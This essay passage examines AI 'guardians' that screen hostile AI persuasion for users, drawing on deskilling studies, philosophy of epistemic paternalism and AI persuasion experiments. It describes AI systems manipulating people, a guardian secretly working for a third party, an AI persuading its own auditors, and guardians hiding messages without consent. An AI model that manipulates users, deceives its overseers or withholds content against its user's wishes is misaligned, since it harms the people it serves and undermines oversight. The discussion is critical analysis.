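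In the guardian's defence, nobody is entitled to the woman's attention. She has always been free to throw away letters from strangers, and the campaigner would have no complaint if she did. The guardian is harder to defend when the woman never made that choice and would have wanted the letter, or when one company's guardian discards such letters for every customer. The campaigner can't easily object, because she isn't the guardian's user and probably doesn't know that it removed anything.

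The guardian could tell an honest campaigner that it had held back her letter for urging a quick transfer, and she could then add the fee schedule and drop the deadline. But a hostile persuader would receive the same notices, and could keep rewording a message until the notices stopped.

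## Does relying on a guardian weaken the ability to judge alone?

The better a guardian works, the less practice its user gets at judging alone. If the retired woman's guardian catches nearly every fraud, she seldom has to decide for herself whether someone is honest, and she makes few mistakes she could learn from. After some years she may be worse at judging honesty than she was before she had the guardian. Switching it off would then leave her in more danger than if she had never had one.

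There is good evidence that guardians can protect their users, since wardens cut the success of hostile persuaders by more than half. In several experiments, people also did less of the work themselves when an AI system would do it for them. The evidence that their unaided judgment then declines is mixed, and no study considered here has followed a guardian's users long enough to find out what they lose when they stop using it.

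The loss of a guardian's help is easy to confuse with a loss of skill. Suppose the woman would fall for 5 of every 100 hostile approaches (messages, calls and visits) without a guardian and for 1 with it. If the guardian breaks down on its first day, she falls for 4 more than she would have with its help, but she has lost no skill. If years of relying on it have raised her unaided figure to 10, she falls for 9 more when it breaks down, and 5 of those come from lost skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) calls the immediate difference the *tool-removal cost* and warns that it doesn't measure skill loss. The paper proposes measuring the lasting effect of AI help by testing people later, without AI and on new claims, and comparing them with people who practised in some other way or not at all.

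### A month of checking news with an AI

The closest existing test is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, in which Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They recruited 105 British and American adults, of whom 67 completed all three sessions over four weeks and passed the attention checks. In each session, participants judged four headlines alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged new headlines without help.

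The chatbot raised participants' accuracy on the items they discussed with it by an average of 21.3 percentage points, but they didn't get better at judging alone. At the start of the last session, before any help, they were 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of the first, a drop that could be due to chance. On the new items they judged right after using the chatbot, they were 15.3 points less accurate than in the first session, which is much harder to explain by chance.

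Nearly all of the second decline came from fake items. Accuracy on those fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. If participants had only become more trusting, they should have judged more of the real items correctly, unless they were already getting almost all of them right. So their discernment seems to have declined, at least for the few minutes after they used the chatbot.

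Whether the chatbot was responsible is less clear. Rani and colleagues had no group that did the same task for a month without AI, so boredom or tiredness could explain some of the decline. They also spread just 49 items over the three sessions, and the later fakes may have been harder. Participants partly recovered between sessions, which looks more like fatigue or a temporary habit of relying on the chatbot than a lasting loss of ability.

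The study is better evidence that the chatbot taught people little. The margin of error around the 6.8-point fall runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so any improvement was probably small. Yet some participants thought they had learned a lot. One said in the first session that the AI hadn't taught them to spot false information, but said in the last that it had taught them to compare sources. The woman may also misjudge whether her guardian is making her shrewder.

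Another participant said that the chatbot had checked the sources, "so I was fairly passive". That was reasonable, because the researchers had removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong in testing, so people had little to gain by checking its work. A real guardian makes mistakes, and a user who discovers them might stay more alert.

### Less practice and fewer corrections

Help from an AI can quickly affect how well people work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant that already had the answers to 11 fraction problems, then removed it without warning for three more. The 308 people who had had the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the 277 who had worked alone. The session took about 15 minutes, and the experiment corrected a flaw in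 an earlier one.

Participants who gave a wrong answer saw the correct solution, so those who copied the assistant's answers would have had few errors to learn from. Similarly, a user whose guardian removes every fraud never sees one to learn from. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%.

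That last comparison doesn't show that asking for answers caused the damage, because people chose how to use the assistant. The few who said they had ignored it solved 89%, well above the people who never had one. The assistant is unlikely to have taught them fractions if they ignored it, so they were probably more capable or more determined to begin with, although a short test beforehand hadn't shown it. Nobody in the experiment lost money by giving up, either, so a pensioner protecting her savings has more reason to make an effort than they did.

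A trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), described in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), found a larger effect in about 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than those without it, but 17% worse in an exam taken unaided. But the students were still learning the skill, whereas the retired woman has spent decades deciding whom to trust. The result may apply more to a fifteen-year-old who grows up with a guardian and never learns to judge without one.

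Office workers also report less critical thinking when they have more confidence in the AI. This finding comes from a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues (not the team behind the Washington Post experiment), summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), in which 319 people described 936 uses of generative AI at work. According to *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026), greater self-confidence went with more critical thinking, and workers' effort shifted from producing material to checking and combining it.

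These are people's own accounts of how hard they thought, so they can't show that anyone lost an ability. The workers may simply have trusted the AI with tasks that needed little thought. But the shift towards checking is less reassuring when the AI is a guardian, because a guardian takes over the checking. The user then has to check the guardian's work, usually with less information than the guardian has.

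Other tools have done no such harm. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' problem-solving skills. Trattner also mentions an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which AI help improved people's decisions without any detectable loss of skill afterwards. A calculator does the arithmetic and leaves the student to work out what to calculate. Similarly, a guardian that looks up a fund's fees leaves the user to decide what to make of them, but one that says whether the adviser is honest makes the judgement for the user.

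### Doctors who worked with and without AI

Medicine offers evidence about people who already had a skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. The study looked only at examinations done without AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

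Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, but using it on other patients | After giving AI up |
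|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% | – |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

The Norwegian trial found no lasting harm or benefit. The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but their apparent gain afterwards nearly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

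The trial doesn't refute the Polish result. For experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall to roughly 23%, almost as large a drop as in the Polish study. AI hadn't helped those doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. The Polish study is also limited, because it compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, and the patients may have changed between them.

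Pedersen and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI.

Even a temporary loss would matter to the retired woman because, like the Polish doctors, she would usually have AI help only some of the time. Her guardian might read her mail and watch her banking app but have no access to her landline or front door. If she grows less alert because the guardian usually checks for her, a fraudster, unlike a polyp, can deliberately approach her where it can't check, even if she would recover within months of giving it up.

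### What people hand over to a chatbot

Tests of skill don't show whether people come to regret relying on AI in everyday life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such regret in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, all with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time. The team used Claude models to rate whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, or take over judgments and actions that ought to reflect the user's own values.

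Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Milder cases were far more common on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three harms.

Some users seemed unable to manage without the chatbot, asking it whether to shower or eat first, for example. Conversations with more signs of dependence were more likely to have the potential for harm. That doesn't show that dependence caused the harm, because a crisis may make a person both dependent and easier to mislead.

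The users' ratings are perhaps the most useful finding for guardians. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least a moderate potential for harm. Ratings were much lower than average when users had acted on the chatbot's words in ways that clashed with their own values, often by sending messages it had drafted and then regretting it. But ratings stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. A company that judged its guardian by user satisfaction would learn about the mistakes users noticed, but would count some of the mistakes they missed as successes.

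The study looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow anyone over time or test what they could do alone. Sharma and colleagues also think losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to know what they value or to act accordingly. Someone with satellite navigation, for example, loses little by forgetting how to steer by the stars.

### Is a guardian like a good doctor?

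Philosophers have a more general defence of dependence. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) observed that he believed many things without having the evidence for them. According to *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007), he could imagine collecting the evidence for some of these beliefs, but had neither the time nor the intellect to do so for all of them. Hardwig argued that if a layperson has good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a belief, the layperson has good reason to hold it too. On this view, refusing to think for oneself can be the rational choice.

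Patients defer to experts whenever they take a prescribed drug without reading the trials, and nobody says they have given up their autonomy. A patient who worked out the dose herself would probably get it wrong. Almassi rejects Hardwig's claim that people who defer to experts have no evidence, but agrees that depending on experts is important. A doctor's word can be evidence for a patient who knows something about the doctor.

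The woman would need to know something similar about her guardian, and she can't learn much about it from her own experience. Even if it has caught 30 frauds in a row, it could still miss nearly one in ten. She will probably notice a fraud it misses, because her money disappears, but not honest advice it removes. Patients can't judge their doctors much better from experience, but doctors have to pass exams and hold licences, and their colleagues may notice bad work. Guardians would need an equivalent, such as published results from independent tests on both honest and hostile messages. Marchal and colleagues, who also cite Hardwig, similarly make trust in AI agents conditional on demonstrated competence and on claims that others can test and could disprove.

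A patient who doubts a diagnosis can also see another doctor. The woman could consult a second guardian, but it would add little if it ran on the same model and made the same mistakes. Her son or the bank's fraud department might be more useful, provided they weren't relying on the same guardian. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that thinking for oneself is still an appropriate ideal for people who serve as experts. If so, most people might safely depend on guardians as long as fraud investigators and the people who test guardians kept up their own skills. The woman would still have to recognise when she needed a second opinion, and she may be losing some of that skill.

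Relying on the guardian also leaves her more vulnerable when it fails. In the earlier example, she fell for 5 in 100 hostile approaches before she had a guardian. After years of reliance, she falls for 1 in 100 with it and 10 in 100 without it. If the guardian covers 90% of hostile approaches, she falls for about 2 in 100 overall, so she is better off despite the lost skill. If it covers less than about 56%, she is worse off than if she had never had it.

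Hostile persuaders can lower that share by moving to whatever the guardian doesn't cover. The comparison with a doctor is weakest here, because the timing of an illness doesn't depend on whether the doctor is away.

### Dependence she would accept

Even a reliable guardian might make the woman dependent in a way she wouldn't want. A reasonable test is whether she would endorse this dependence on reflection, although the guardian may already have shaped the opinions she would use to judge it. Her answer is more trustworthy if she first considers the question before she relies on the guardian, and if she later learns about its mistakes and the skills she has lost as well as the frauds it caught.

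Suppose that after five years of letting the guardian check senders' addresses, look up commissions and confirm that firms have a licence, she has forgotten how to do any of this herself. She has seen the guardian's results in independent tests, can ring her bank on a number she already has, and moves no money on days when the guardian isn't working. She would probably be content with this arrangement even after learning how much she had forgotten. The skills she has lost are closer to steering by the stars than to deciding what to do with her savings, which she still does herself.

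Now suppose she has also asked the guardian, every time, whether to move her money. It has always advised caution, and she has always been pleased with the advice. When her son asks why she never invested in the cheap, broad fund, she can say only that the guardian advised against it. She no longer knows how large a loss she could live with or what she is saving for, and she is afraid to decide without the guardian. She may be no poorer as a result. But she started using it to protect herself from fraud, and she would have good reason to object if she saw that relying on it had left her unable to make decisions about her own savings.

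Another person might accept even this. Gwern's great-aunt may well be relieved that her daughter now screens everything. Someone who expects her memory to fail might choose the same while she is well. The retired woman could write down now which decisions she would hand over if her memory failed, and which she would want to keep making herself even if she made them less well.

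## How much paternalism can defence against hostile AI justify?

The retired woman's list of decisions to hand over would give her guardian permission in advance, but some messages will be of a kind she never imagined. If the guardian hides one of these for her own good without asking her, it acts paternalistically. Philosophers argued about this kind of interference long before anyone proposed AI guardians, often starting from courtroom examples.

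### What a judge may keep from a jury

In a 1991 paper, "Epistemic Paternalism", the philosopher Alvin Goldman defended judges who keep evidence such as a defendant's past crimes from a jury. He argued more generally that someone who controls what another person sees need not always pass on all the relevant evidence, even when doing so would take almost no effort or money. Good's theorem is no objection to this, because it applies to ideal reasoners, and jurors are not ideal.

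Goldman also accepted, as Bernal and Axtell (2020) explain in *Epistemic Paternalism*, that the case for withholding evidence depends on who controls it, how much power they have, how far their control extends and what rights citizens have. On these points a guardian looks much worse than a judge. A judge rules on one trial, where lawyers for both sides can object, whereas a guardian would rule in private, for years, on everything the woman receives, with nobody to speak for the sender. Bernal and Axtell add that people who agree to serve as jurors accept that the court will keep some things from them.

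It is also unclear whether courts withhold evidence mainly to protect jurors from their own mistakes. Dufraimont (2008) calls this the orthodox explanation but notes that scholars have criticised it and proposed others. Pritchard, in *Law*, observes that some rules of evidence make a correct verdict less likely, and explains them as safeguards against convicting innocent people. A judge who excludes evidence may therefore be protecting the defendant, whereas an AI guardian that filters the woman's inbox has no defendant to protect.

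Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij gave the fullest defence of such interference in his 2013 book *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence*. He argues that people left to themselves make predictable errors, and that a well-designed environment can help them form beliefs in an informed way. He sets two conditions. Under the *burden-of-proof condition*, the person who interferes must have reason to think that everyone affected will probably end up better informed. Under the *alignment condition*, any other relevant reasons, such as health or money, must favour interfering or at least not count against it. The interferer therefore never has to weigh the benefit of true beliefs against losses of other kinds.

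A strict reading of the burden-of-proof condition rules out nearly any guardian with many users. If each removal has a 95% chance of helping the user it affects, and the errors are independent, the chance that 14 removals all help is slightly less than half. A looser reading requires only that each person will probably benefit. The same guardian easily meets that requirement, but its maker could then knowingly let one user in twenty lose an honest message.

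### Why improve anyone's beliefs?

In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock asks what makes better beliefs valuable enough to justify interfering. She considers two answers and argues that neither helps the epistemic paternalist.

One justification for epistemic paternalism is that better beliefs make people's lives go better. Epistemic paternalism is then just ordinary paternalism, and interfering only to improve people's beliefs would be as arbitrary as interfering only to improve their teeth. This justification could also support deceiving people, because some may be better off with false beliefs. Exaggerating the dangers of drugs might keep people away from them. A placebo may work only if the doctor deceives the patient, and a patient who hears about a side effect may develop it for that reason alone. By the same reasoning, a guardian could protect the woman's savings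 by falsely telling her that the fund had closed.

The other answer is that better beliefs are valuable in themselves, whether or not they improve a person's life. The paternalist must then explain why this value outweighs *personal sovereignty*, a person's right to decide matters that mainly concern herself. Bullock doubts that anyone can. According to Croce (2020) in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, Bullock argues that every paternalistic interference infringes sovereignty. Because this is always a reason against interfering, she concludes that no interference can satisfy the alignment condition.

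A guardian's defenders can accept the first answer, since they mostly want to protect people's money, safety and relationships. But if they do, they can't defend hiding a message by saying that the guardian merely improves the woman's information. They have to defend hiding the message as they would defend taking away her bank card, and they need a separate rule against lying to her.

Croce tries to defend epistemic paternalism by distinguishing sovereignty from another kind of autonomy, which he takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. This is a condition that comes in degrees and includes the ability and opportunity to choose rationally, as well as virtues such as good judgment and self-reliance. Croce argues that an interference can infringe a person's sovereignty and still be justified if it makes her more autonomous in this sense, even if it also makes her less happy.

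Croce's example is Sarah, who grew up in a village where everyone believes conspiracy theories about the CIA. She has asked her friend Mary not to discuss the subject. Mary invites her to dinner and anyway shows her evidence against the theories, along with articles about how closed communities keep such beliefs going. He thinks Mary is right, because Sarah can now judge for herself.

Even if he is correct, the example supports adding notes and rebuttals much better than it supports removing messages. Mary takes nothing away from Sarah, who can argue back or leave the table and still has everything her village told her. When a guardian hides a message, its user doesn't get to judge it, so hiding it rarely improves her judgment.

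Croce also admits that it is hard to say who is competent to run their own inquiries. He imagines a recruiter, Jerry, who is unaware of his bias against women. His colleague Kate removes identifying details from the CVs before Jerry reads them. If an unnoticed bias makes Jerry incompetent, almost everybody is incompetent about something, and a guardian's maker could find grounds for interfering with any user.

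### Why not ask her?

Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, accepts the courtroom case but objects to extending it. A jury has one fixed question to answer, whereas most people's questions change as they learn. In his example, you overhear a stranger in a library say she wants to read about the Vietnam War, and you hide an unreliable book before she reaches the shelf. You may have done her a favour, but she might have become interested in something the book covers well despite its faults, and you could have found out by talking to her.

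He adds that people have limited energy for thinking, and that the stranger can usually tell better than you can whether she would now gain more from new information or from going over what she already knows. Simpson's model of good help is a chess coach who recommends what to study next but lets the player's interest and state of mind guide the session.

In the woman's case, a guardian that removed every investment article would assume that she still wanted only to keep her deposits safe. But she might have started to wonder how pension funds work, or what she could leave to her son. The guardian could easily find out by asking her.

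Simpson concedes that consulting people is difficult on a large scale, because nobody can go through social media one user at a time. Governments and platforms face this difficulty, but a guardian serves one person and can talk to her at any time. His objection therefore applies more strongly to guardians than to the public campaigns against misinformation that he mostly discusses.

As an exception, Simpson allows interference without consultation where consulting would derail the person's learning. A fraud in progress may be such a case, since asking the woman whether she wants to read an urgent plea, supposedly from her son in hospital, tells her most of what it says. But the guardian could have asked her in advance how to handle pleas of that kind.

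### Facebook's Click-Gap

The best-known dispute about this kind of online filtering concerns a ranking rule called Click-Gap, which Facebook announced in April 2019. The rule compares how many visitors a website gets through Facebook with how many it gets from the rest of the internet. Websites that depend almost entirely on Facebook for visitors are more likely to carry fake news, so Facebook moved links to them further down users' feeds.

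Castro, Pham and Rubel (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism Online*, defend the rule by asking whether anyone it affects could reasonably reject it. They compare it with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook filtered cheerful or gloomy posts from the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether emotions spread. They consider the experiment wrong because Facebook used people without giving them a chance to consent, and for little more than curiosity.

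Castro and colleagues argue that Facebook's Click-Gap rule doesn't use anyone, since users can still follow and post what they like, and publishers of fake news can keep publishing. They argue that it even supports users' autonomy, because people generally want accurate beliefs and wouldn't endorse beliefs they got from fake news. They still call the rule epistemic paternalism, because Facebook wanted to make users better informed and would have gone ahead whether or not users liked it. They conclude that many such policies should be a permanent part of life online.

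Castro and colleagues' argument works best if Click-Gap demotes only fake news, but it never checks whether an article is true. Donohue (2023), in *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users*, grants that it will demote some good content and may favour mainstream news over small independent publications. Castro and colleagues don't answer the complaint of a reader who stops seeing an honest local website as a result.

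Donohue's main objection is that Click-Gap is not paternalistic and that the label distracts from what matters. On the definition that Castro and colleagues use, a company acts paternalistically only if it interferes solely to make users better informed. Meta, which owns Facebook, presumably also wanted to make money, so Click-Gap would not count as paternalistic. A company could then avoid the charge by caring less about its users, which we should not encourage.

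Donohue argues that what matters is who has the right to make the decision. A mother may insist that her son wear a coat on a freezing day, but it would be strange for her to insist on the colour. Meta owns the news feed, but Donohue thinks users and society also have a claim to some control over it, because it influences what many people believe, some users have no real alternative, and Meta keeps changing it after people have joined.

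This is a more useful test for guardians than the label "paternalism". The woman's private mail is much more clearly hers to control than a Facebook feed. Even if Facebook may demote a doubtful website without asking anyone, it doesn't follow that a guardian's maker may hide a letter addressed to her. The maker has a slightly stronger case for filtering her social feed, because a company was already ranking the posts for her.

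### Deception, advance consent and harm to others

Feinberg's *soft paternalism* justifies some interference without overriding anyone's voluntary choices. It permits interference only where a choice is not voluntary, for example because the person is deceived. In John Stuart Mill's classic example, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he wants to cross the river, not fall into it. Feinberg also allows a brief intervention to find out whether a choice is voluntary, which suits an AI guardian because it will often be unable to tell.

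Suppose the woman is about to send money to a caller who sounds like her son. If the caller is a stranger, a guardian that holds the payment protects her choice, because she means to send the money to her son. But Mill's bystander must let go once the man knows the bridge is unsafe and still wants to cross. Similarly, telling the woman about the chatbot's hidden commission deals with that deception, and if she still wants the fund, the guardian has no soft paternalist reason to stop her. So soft paternalism justifies a delay and an explanation far more often than a permanent removal.

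How much a guardian may interfere also depends on what counts as deception. Nearly every advertisement leaves something out, so a guardian that treated every omission as deception could interfere with almost anything. A better test is whether the user would choose differently if she knew the missing fact. The guardian can often find out by telling her.

Consent in advance is a more secure basis, because a guardian that follows a rule its user really agreed to isn't acting paternalistically. The rule can bind her even if she later objects, as when Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. She might tell her guardian, "If I try to send more than a month's pension to someone new, make me wait a day, however much I protest."

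How much this justifies depends on how specific her consent was. If she only agreed to "protection from harmful content" on a set-up screen, the guardian learns very little about whether to hide the bank's advice. Her interests may also change, as Simpson's readers' do, so permission she gave five years ago may no longer reflect what she wants. And a hostile persuader has a strong reason to talk her into withdrawing consent mid-conversation. A waiting period she chose would protect her against this, but if she could never remove it, she would be under somebody else's power.

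Interfering with someone to protect other people is not paternalistic. Croce notes that even if Kate may not interfere with Jerry for his own good, she may do so to protect the candidates, who have a right to a fair assessment. Castro and colleagues likewise point to people who catch diseases because others believed false claims about vaccines. If a hostile program tried to use the woman's computer to defraud everyone in her address book, her guardian could block it without deciding what was good for her.

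But this usually justifies stopping an action, not hiding an argument. The guardian can stop the program from emailing its user's friends and still let her read the message that recommended it. Nearly any political opinion might eventually harm somebody if enough people voted on it, so a guardian that hid opinions for this reason would soon become a censor. It would also be working for the public against its own user, which she never asked it to do.

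### Does very strong persuasion change the answer?

All this assumes that the woman can decide for herself once she knows the relevant facts. If an AI system could talk her into anything, telling her about its commission would do little good. Recent evidence shows that AI systems are highly persuasive, but far from able to talk people into anything.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants discussed a British policy by text for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether they were talking to a human persuader or an AI system. They rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

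| Human persuaders | How far they moved people | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

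In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children asked people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Their conversations raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, while conversations with an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems seem to have won largely by supplying more information. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

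This suggests that slowing the persuader down could be a mild defence. If the woman's guardian passed on a chatbot's replies at the pace of a human letter-writer, she would have more time to think and lose none of the content. But the experiment both shortened and delayed the messages, so the effect of delay alone is unknown. If the guardian also shortened the replies, it would have to choose what to leave out, which brings back all the problems of summaries.

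The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants in the three policy experiments again five to ten months later, and 2,782 replied. In this group, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

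A bank transfer remains in effect even though the opinion that prompted it may fade within a year. This favours a guardian that delays irreversible actions over one that tries to keep its user's opinions unchanged.

The AI also didn't take away people's ability to disagree. Of the participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. About half of those who talked to an AI still didn't support the policy. If persuasiveness alone made a listener's choice involuntary, soft paternalism would also allow a guardian to screen out world-champion debaters.

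The experiments may understate what a hostile persuader could do. The persuaders in them were strangers who usually had one conversation of about 15 minutes on a topic, whereas a companion chatbot could talk to the woman every day for a year. It could also learn a lot about her, although researchers disagree about how much that helps. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts the small benefit from personalisation in Hackenburg's earlier study with a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. On the other hand, the participants were paid and had little to lose, and people may be much harder to persuade when their savings are at stake.

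### What alignment researchers fear

Some researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about persuaders far more capable than these. Wei Dai argued in "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" (2018) that attackers have an advantage. An AI can learn to manipulate people by trial and error, because it is easy to measure whether someone does what the attacker wants. Training an AI to defend people is much harder, because nobody has a clear way to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion. Dai also worried that well-meaning AI systems might accidentally corrupt people's values, for instance by presenting arguments or temptations that human minds handle badly.

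Paul Christiano raises a related concern in "The strategy-stealing assumption" (2019). The assumption is that whatever a badly motivated AI could do to gain influence, people with trustworthy AI could do equally well. Persuasion might be an exception. If the woman's guardian does whatever she wants, an attacker can change what she wants instead of defeating the guardian. In "Decoupling deliberation from competition" (2021), Christiano hopes for people to be able to work out what they value without competition for money and power deciding it for them. Beth Barnes, in "Risks from AI persuasion" (2021), adds that very persuasive systems might arrive before AI that is dangerous in other ways, and might leave societies less able to think clearly about what comes next.

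These arguments are a good reason to build defences, but they don't show that a guardian should hide whatever might change its user's mind. Dai considers cutting off all outside contact, including with other people who might be repeating an AI's arguments, and thinks this would be very damaging to a person's moral development. Christiano also expects many people to find isolation too great a sacrifice.

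The wardens' success against stronger persuaders is some evidence against Dai's asymmetry. But those persuaders had not spent years practising against wardens, and the wardens' false alarms came from the confusion Dai predicted.

### If she can't judge the persuader, can she judge the guardian?

The more helpless a user is against AI persuasion, the stronger the case for a guardian seems. But the guardian is also an AI system, and a user who can't tell when a chatbot is misleading her may not be able to tell when her guardian is.

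Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for this worry. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI with bad aims could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

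A dishonest guardian could also do more damage than a dishonest chatbot, because it is involved in everything. Suppose that 10 of the woman's next 1,000 decisions involve a hostile persuader. At the wardens' measured rate, an honest guardian prevents about 3.5 bad decisions. A guardian secretly working for someone else prevents none, and if it leads her astray in 5% of all her decisions, it causes 50 bad ones. If all bad decisions are equally harmful and false alarms do no harm, a guardian is worth having only if the chance that it is dishonest is below about 6.5%.

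That chance can be higher if the guardian has fewer powers. If it can only add notes with links she can follow, a dishonest one might mislead her in 0.5% of her decisions instead of 5%. She would then be better off with a guardian as long as the chance that it was dishonest was below about 41%. The figures are invented, but they show why the difficulty of judging AI systems is a reason to limit a guardian's powers as well as to want one.

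The symmetry objection also leaves out differences in how she encounters the two systems. A persuader chooses when to approach her and may rush her. She can take her time choosing a guardian, with her son's help and after reading how it did in independent tests, and she needn't follow each of its arguments. This answers the objection only if she can get trustworthy test results and the guardian still behaves as it did in the tests.

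A guardian's defenders can't consistently claim both that a user's judgment is too weak for her to read a sales pitch and that her consent makes the guardian legitimate. They can reasonably say that she judges well when she has time and badly under pressure, but that supports protecting her at particular moments, under rules she made when she was calm.

### A test of proportionality

A guardian can combine these considerations by asking five questions before it interferes. How bad would the harm be? How likely is it? Could the user undo it? Would something less intrusive work nearly as well? Has she agreed to this kind of interference, or would she probably have agreed if asked?

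| | A cloned voice asks for money | A companion chatbot urges isolation | An accurate but one-sided political argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | She could lose thousands of pounds | She could lose touch with her family and friends | She might change her mind or her vote |
| Probability | Uncertain, but a call to her son can settle it | Hard to judge from any one conversation | High that it influences her, low that it harms her |
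| Reversibility | The money may be gone within minutes | Partly reversible, but less so each month | She can reconsider, although not after voting |
| Less intrusive means | Hold the payment and ring him | Point out the pattern and ask about it | Offer the other side |
| Consent | Nearly anyone would agree in advance | Doubtful, because she enjoys the companion | Unlikely, unless she dislikes political messages |

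In the case of the cloned voice, the guardian should hold the payment even if it is far from sure that the voice is fake. If the caller wants £4,000 and the chance of a fake is only 5%, the expected loss is still £200, and most people would accept a ten-minute delay to avoid it. Hanging up at the same odds would be much harder to defend, because the guardian would cut off her real son 19 times out of 20. Once he has answered his own phone and said that he isn't the one calling, the guardian may end the call. Soft paternalism covers both steps, because the deception makes her choice involuntary.

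The companion is a harder case. Suppose it has told the woman for weeks that her son only rings when he wants something, and that she would enjoy Sunday more if she stayed home and talked to it. It may be keeping her away from people because its maker earns more when she talks to it longer. But a good friend sometimes tells a person to see less of her family, and if her son is taking her money, the companion may be right.

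No single message here would justify removal, and a guardian that judged the messages one at a time might miss the pattern. A guardian that looks at them together can tell her, "In the past month your companion has advised you against seeing four different people. Would you like to talk to one of them?" That gives her something to check and leaves the decision with her. If she had asked beforehand for limits on companions, the guardian could enforce them. A guardian that cut her off from everyone it distrusted would also be isolating her, so without her permission it should block the companion only in an emergency, such as when the companion urges her to stop taking her heart medicine and she seems about to do so.

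The political argument gives the guardian the least reason to interfere. Suppose a campaign's chatbot sends the woman twenty true claims in favour of a pension reform and none against it. It might well persuade her, but she isn't deceived about the reform, and people have always heard one-sided arguments from those who care about a cause. The guardian could offer her the best reply from the other side, provided it did the same when the other side wrote to her. If the chatbot posed as a neighbour or hid who was paying for it, the guardian should tell her.

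A campaign whose chatbots held the same conversation with ten million voters could change the result of an election, so the harm might be serious even if each voter lost very little. But having guardians hide the messages would be disproportionate. Deciding which true arguments those ten million people could read would give the guardians' makers at least as much influence over the election as the campaign had. Laws requiring campaigns to disclose who pays for their chatbots would deal with more of the problem, and voters could debate those laws in public.

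## Which designs leave the final judgment with the user?

A guardian that interferes only in proportion to the danger can still end up making its user's decisions. If the retired woman accepts every note it writes, her freedom to disagree has no effect. To judge a design, we need to know what she sees, what she can do in response, which worry the design addresses and how it fails.

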